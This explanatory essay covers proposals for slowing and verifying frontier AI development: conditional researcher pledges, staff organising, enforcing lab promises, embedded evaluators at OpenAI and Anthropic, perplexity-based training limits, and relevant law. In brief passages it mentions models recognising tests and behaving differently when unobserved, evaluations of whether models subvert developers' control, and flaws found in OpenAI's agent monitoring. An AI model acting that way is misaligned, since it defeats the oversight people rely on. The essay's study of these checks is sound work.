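An employee may be willing to stop work if 50 colleagues do, but not to stop first and hope that they follow. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, addresses this with a conditional promise. Each researcher would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier lab had made the same promise. The proposal does not specify K or N. "Walking away" could mean taking unpaid leave, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

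The proposal was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who decided to halt their work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A survey would first find out whether any version of the pledge appealed to lab staff. A secure website would then collect real names and keep them secret unless the pledge's condition was met. It would publish only a running tally for each lab, without naming the labs.

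A conditional pledge would let the protest at Granovetter's second lab spread beyond one person. Suppose the pledge takes effect when 50 people have signed. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign straight away, because she will never have to act with fewer than 49 others. Exactly 50 employees have such thresholds, so they all stop work together and nobody has to go first. The employee with a threshold of 50 then joins them, and the rest follow.

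Secrecy also removes one insincere reason for signing, which is to win praise from colleagues. Someone might still sign just to inflate the tally, believing that the stoppage will never happen. Like OpenAI's old promise to stop competing, the pledge requires no sacrifice until its condition is nearly met. Signers would have to be able to withdraw, at least when they changed jobs, and some might do so as the tally approached N.

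The requirement for N people at *every* lab makes the condition very hard to meet. The provisional list of labs has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If six of them each had a 90% chance of reaching N and the seventh had a 10% chance, all seven would reach it about 5% of the time, assuming the chances were independent. If N were 100, July's letter would have had too few supporters at Meta, even though it didn't ask anyone to stop working.

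Leaving out the weakest labs would make a stoppage easier to start, but it would achieve less. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. The proposal's author includes the Chinese labs, but their staff might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs, and the author asks whether a stoppage without those labs would be worthwhile.

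The website has to confirm that signers work at the labs, or outsiders could fill it with false names. The obvious check is to email signers at their work addresses, but their employers may be able to see those messages. The author concedes that there is probably no way to verify signers without risk. If the list leaked before enough people had signed to protect one another, managers would have the names of everyone prepared to stop work.

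The pledge doesn't protect anyone once the stoppage begins, and a lab could dismiss people who refused to work. Foreign staff on H-1B visas, a common permit for skilled workers in the United States, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the country were educated elsewhere, according to figures the author cites, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Signing the same pledge could therefore be much riskier for a recent graduate from India than for a wealthy American founder.

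A lab might also manage without the staff who stopped work. One reader worried that progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs still needed their staff but that a walkout might not matter for much longer. If Claude already "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, as the company says, a three-month stoppage by 100 of its researchers will delay less work than it would have a year earlier.

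In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. He returned within days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and they were trying to restore their chief executive rather than stop the company's main work. Researchers who stopped work over safety could not count on a similar job offer or on their chief executive's support.

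Researchers may decline to sign a pledge for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is, such as their visa status or doubts about the website's security. A failed pledge therefore wouldn't necessarily show that researchers are reluctant to act or that the industry can't regulate itself, though the author thinks it would be useful for showing both.

### A union for safety

Another approach, proposed in November 2026, was for safety-minded staff to organise as workers. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already helping those who were interested. American labor law protects "concerted activity", which can mean as few as two employees acting together over their working conditions, so staff wouldn't have to win a vote for a formal union to be protected. The law forbids employers to fire people for belonging to such a group or planning demands together.

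This approach addresses some of the conditional pledge's gaps. Colleagues could talk to each other directly instead of relying on a secret website, and they could start with small demands. The law also protects strikes over working conditions, which many safety issues affect, including whistleblower protection and the size of safety teams. Supporters add that self-improving AI would also replace AI researchers, so staff who don't fear extinction might still join to protect their jobs.

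The protection has gaps. Workers who strike over a purely political demand can lose it, and an employer can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. The law doesn't cover supervisors, which may exclude many of the senior researchers whose departure would hurt a lab most. American law also doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. A lab can give another reason for a dismissal, as the three researchers accuse OpenAI of doing, and the employee would then have to prove that reason false.

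Supporters base their case more on the scarcity of top researchers than on the law. They argue that a lab can't easily replace a dozen of its best researchers, would look terrible if it tried, and would therefore rather negotiate. This is persuasive for those researchers, but a recruiter or a junior engineer has far less bargaining power and would depend on them to strike on his or her behalf. The top researchers' own power will also shrink as AI takes over more of their work, and supporters think this could start as soon as 2027.

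Their boldest claim is that unions at different companies can negotiate with each other under less antitrust scrutiny than the companies themselves, which take a legal risk if they agree with rivals to slow down. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and say that Anthropic will do so if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to strike if Anthropic built such a model, and promise to strike if OpenAI did. Neither lab would then need to fear that the other would go first, although Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

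The claim is only partly right. The exemption covers workers who pursue their own interests, but the US Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a union can lose it by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman quietly encouraged his staff to get such a promise from Anthropic's, a court might treat the arrangement as a deal between the companies. Supporters admit that their example may be close to the legal limit, and that a formally recognised union would have a stronger exemption but would have to stick more closely to working conditions. Staff would therefore have the least protection for the demands that worried employees care about most.

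Some supporters would welcome a court case because it would bring publicity and might outlast the race to AGI, but an employee on a visa might not want to be the test case.

A staff group could be useful without striking, by checking whether its lab keeps its promises. If employees who know about a promise raise the chance of catching a breach from 50% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter a lab that would gain 10 from the breach falls from 20 to 12.5. Supporters suggest that staff could demand a date by which their company must let in the outside evaluators it promised in September; staff would notice if none had arrived by then.

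## Checking and enforcing what was promised

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced its first four evaluators and said it was offering "deep access". Some of its former staff immediately accused it of backing away from the promise. Both sides could defend their view because nobody had written down what employee-like access includes.

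For a pledge to bind a lab, outsiders have to know what would break it, and somebody has to be able to see whether that has happened. The lab must also be unable to suppress the report, and must lose something when the report comes out. Let m be the chance that people would recognise the lab's conduct as a breach, o the chance that an observer sees it, and r the chance that the observer can tell the public. If the lab gains G from the breach and loses F when the public finds out, self-interest will keep it honest only if

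m × o × r × F > G

If G is 10 and each of the three chances is 80%, F has to be about 20. If the lab restricts the observer so much that o falls to 20%, F has to be about 78.

Promises are easiest to check when they contain a number. Under AEF-1, a standard several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. There is no comparable way to measure how strongly Anthropic has considered a pause.

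An observer with good access may still miss a breach. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly. Miles Brundage cites the scandal in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* as a sign of how hard it is to verify the safety of even a narrow technology. Frontier models can now recognise some tests without being programmed to. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

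Labs have some good reasons to keep an evaluator's findings secret, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help a hacker. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could publicly confirm a lab's claim without releasing all the evidence. He also wants a global system for rewarding whistleblowers, which would give the public information that doesn't need a lab's approval.

Most evaluators can't impose penalties. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs both a duty to fix faults and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise".

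### Punishing developers that cheat

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can punish one another for breaking promises. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, it has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Developers that finish together split the prize.

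The table uses s = 1.5 and p = 60%, and leaves out the small profits developers make along the way. Payoffs are per round, on a scale where a safe developer that won alone would earn 100.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes 1.5 times as fast but keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it earns 150 × 0.4 = 60. Each developer does better by skipping the precautions, although both would prefer that neither did. At this speed (s = 1.5), the conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between 33% (1 − 1/s) and 78% (1 − 1/(3s)). Below that range, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Above it, developers learn to be safe without any agreement.

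Before each race, the two developers may promise each other to be safe, but the promise takes effect only if both make it. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever of five strategies is earning the most.

| Strategy | Offers the promise? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks its promise |
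| AU-out | No | Always unsafe, and open about it |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks its promise |

Punishment slows both the cheater and the developer that inflicts it. Suppose it reduces the cheater's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The cheater slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and loses the race, because the punisher only slows from 1 to 0.7. If punishment instead reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops while the cheater continues at 0.5, and some cheaters survive in the population.

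Open risk-takers (AU-out) take over when the danger is low, and developers that always play safe (AS-out) take over when it is high. Punishers (PS) are the most common across much of the range in between. They do well partly because they refuse to play safe with anyone who won't promise. An open risk-taker who meets a punisher therefore earns 30 instead of 60, while two punishers earn 50 each.

Han and colleagues also tried punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had promised anything. When punishers could impose severe penalties at little loss to themselves, this discouraged risk-taking even where both developers would have gained from it. When punishers lost a lot by imposing penalties, much unsafe conduct remained where safety would have been better. Letting developers choose whether to promise reduced both problems. An outside institution that punished only broken promises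 had much the same effect, though weaker penalties prevented less unsafe conduct.

The model makes enforcement look easier than it is. In it, developers always find out whether a rival was unsafe in the previous round, so o is 100%. A disaster also harms only the developer that caused it. If it also did harm to the rest of the world equal to the value of the whole prize, having both developers be unsafe would be better for everyone only when the risk was below about 17%, instead of 33%. Labs also have few ways to slow a rival down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheater's public reputation, which works only if the public hears about the breach.

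### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a pledge with almost no punishment for breaking it. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association drew up a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 its members had to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. The association relied on companies' own reports, and for years it expelled no one for failing to follow the codes.

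Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the programme's members with other chemical firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside it.

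In Han's terms, firms could make the promise and break it without losing speed. Membership also seems to have appealed most to firms with the worst reputations, so it was a poor sign that a company was clean. The programme may still have helped in ways these comparisons miss, for example if non-members cleaned up because members had made pollution an embarrassment for the whole industry. But its record makes it hard to expect much from the White House commitments AI companies made in 2023, on which they scored just over 50% on average.

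The industry's association later began to require outside certification. AI labs have moved towards outside checks sooner, though their terms vary a good deal.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, and it went further in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from 21 July to 11 August in which two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.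 OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose that anything had been removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four longer arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
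| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

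The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking a developer's own assessment and testing its models by independent methods. Transluce is mostly checking developers' assessments, while Apollo and METR are mostly testing models independently.

An OpenAI employee could learn things that none of the evaluators can. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore need another way to do it.

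Investigators also have little time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR spent six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A four-month stay gives investigators much more time.

The rules on publication have improved too. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo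 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can still keep evidence out of the reports, but readers will know that something is missing.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power, according to a METR report cited by NPR. METR acknowledged that this benefit and its need for access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with lab employees. Goodfire's independence is less certain, because Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's. He also relays a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it has at least some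 ability to refuse OpenAI.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Labs also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, which is a fair reason to begin cautiously, but Altman's September promise did not mention this caution. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

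By early December some of the evaluators were complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its conditions, which it had described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, fell short of employee-level access.

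Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects OpenAI asked the evaluators to do checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, even though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. This is probably the biggest omission in the evaluators' assignment. An evaluator might notice by chance if OpenAI broke a rule in its own safety framework, but nobody is assigned to look for such breaches.

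### Anthropic's evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators in mid-September. NPR reports that they come from Accenture, a consulting firm, and will have employee-like access. METR's staff also had access by mid-October. Anthropic therefore seems to have come closer to fulfilling its promise on access than OpenAI has.

Accenture has a weaker claim to independence than METR because it also works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Claude. A damaging report could hurt a product that Accenture promotes. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict. It is also less clear what Accenture's evaluators may publish than what Apollo's evaluators may publish.

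OpenAI has linked its new evaluators to the outside checks that the White House accord called for in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord. But little of the credit for them belongs to the accord, because Altman had promised evaluators 17 days before it. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture also came before the accord. It is harder to identify auditors brought in because of the accord at the other signatories, which are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

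The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of Altman's promise, because a lab that has made a strong promise and a weak one on the same subject can choose which to be judged by. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met the accord's looser terms. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the September pledge.

### A speed limit based on pretraining

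OpenAI was much more open about its progress in pretraining. In late November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that labs usually guard closely and asked rivals to be equally transparent. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well each model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before, using a measure called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = – average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

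Lower scores are better. Assuming natural logarithms, each score corresponds to a typical probability, and the table adds what OpenAI associates with each level.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
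| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. If the recent rate held, the score would fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the old rate. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing research.

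Pachocki proposed that labs promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Publishing the figures was a signal that put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors now know more about where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. But showing a steep improvement also makes OpenAI look formidable to investors and recruits. The proposal commits OpenAI to very little so far, since it names neither a limit nor a date, and OpenAI has not offered to stop first. The Hindustan Times noted on 23 November, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, that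 no comparable figures were available from other labs.

Rivals couldn't simply publish the same number, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A rule against going below 0.7 would stop only the second model.

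Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix that problem, but the labs would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, which it presumably won't share with Anthropic. A public text could end up in the training data, and a model might memorise it. One of Brundage's neutral auditors could keep a text secret and test every lab's models on it.

Even a fair score would miss some progress. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A lab could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep improving its models in ways the score doesn't measure.

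### When the law takes over a pledge

A law can add the penalty that a voluntary pledge lacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and explain why. The law also prohibits false statements about whether they are following the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

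New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under these laws, a lab still writes most of its own obligations. A lab that does six weeks of testing may have broken the law if it promised ten, but not if it promised two. The labs with the strongest frameworks therefore take on the most legal risk, which gives them a reason to promise less. The fines are also small by the labs' standards. If skipping a safeguard would save a lab $100 million, a guaranteed fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it, although the bad publicity might.

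The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide sales, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, though they don't have to publish all of it.

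AI laws are weakest on audits. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't make them hire any. The EU AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Illinois legislators considered independent audits in 2026, but NPR reported around the end of September that no law yet required outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators across the United States.

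Courts can also force a company to disclose what it would not show an evaluator. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet answered these claims at trial. If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal messages, including the Slack conversations that OpenAI's evaluators can't read.

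### Agreements between rivals

OpenAI's common limits would face another legal obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule agreements between competitors to restrict output illegal without considering whether the agreements did any good. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

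Safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

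A lab takes much less legal risk if it makes a pledge and a rival independently copies it than if the two agree on the pledge together. Labs can also jointly ask the government to impose a limit, since the law protects petitioning. The pact that Altman hinted at in September would be legally riskier than his public reply to Amodei, even if both led to the same conduct.

Supporters of a coordinated slowdown have proposed that the United States exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. An exemption for AI could let labs agree on testing, the exchange of safety information and the pace of training, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or wages.

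Customers would have some reason to object if three labs all delayed their next models by six months. Each lab could keep charging more for its current model, and the labs might extend the delay because it was profitable. Government supervision would help, but officials would need to understand the danger well enough to know when the delay was no longer improving safety.

An exemption would let labs make an agreement without requiring them to keep it. Under a common limit on pretraining, the most tempting breach would be an undeclared training run. To catch one, an evaluator would have to see how the lab was using all its computing power, which is far more than Apollo can learn by examining one part of one model's training.
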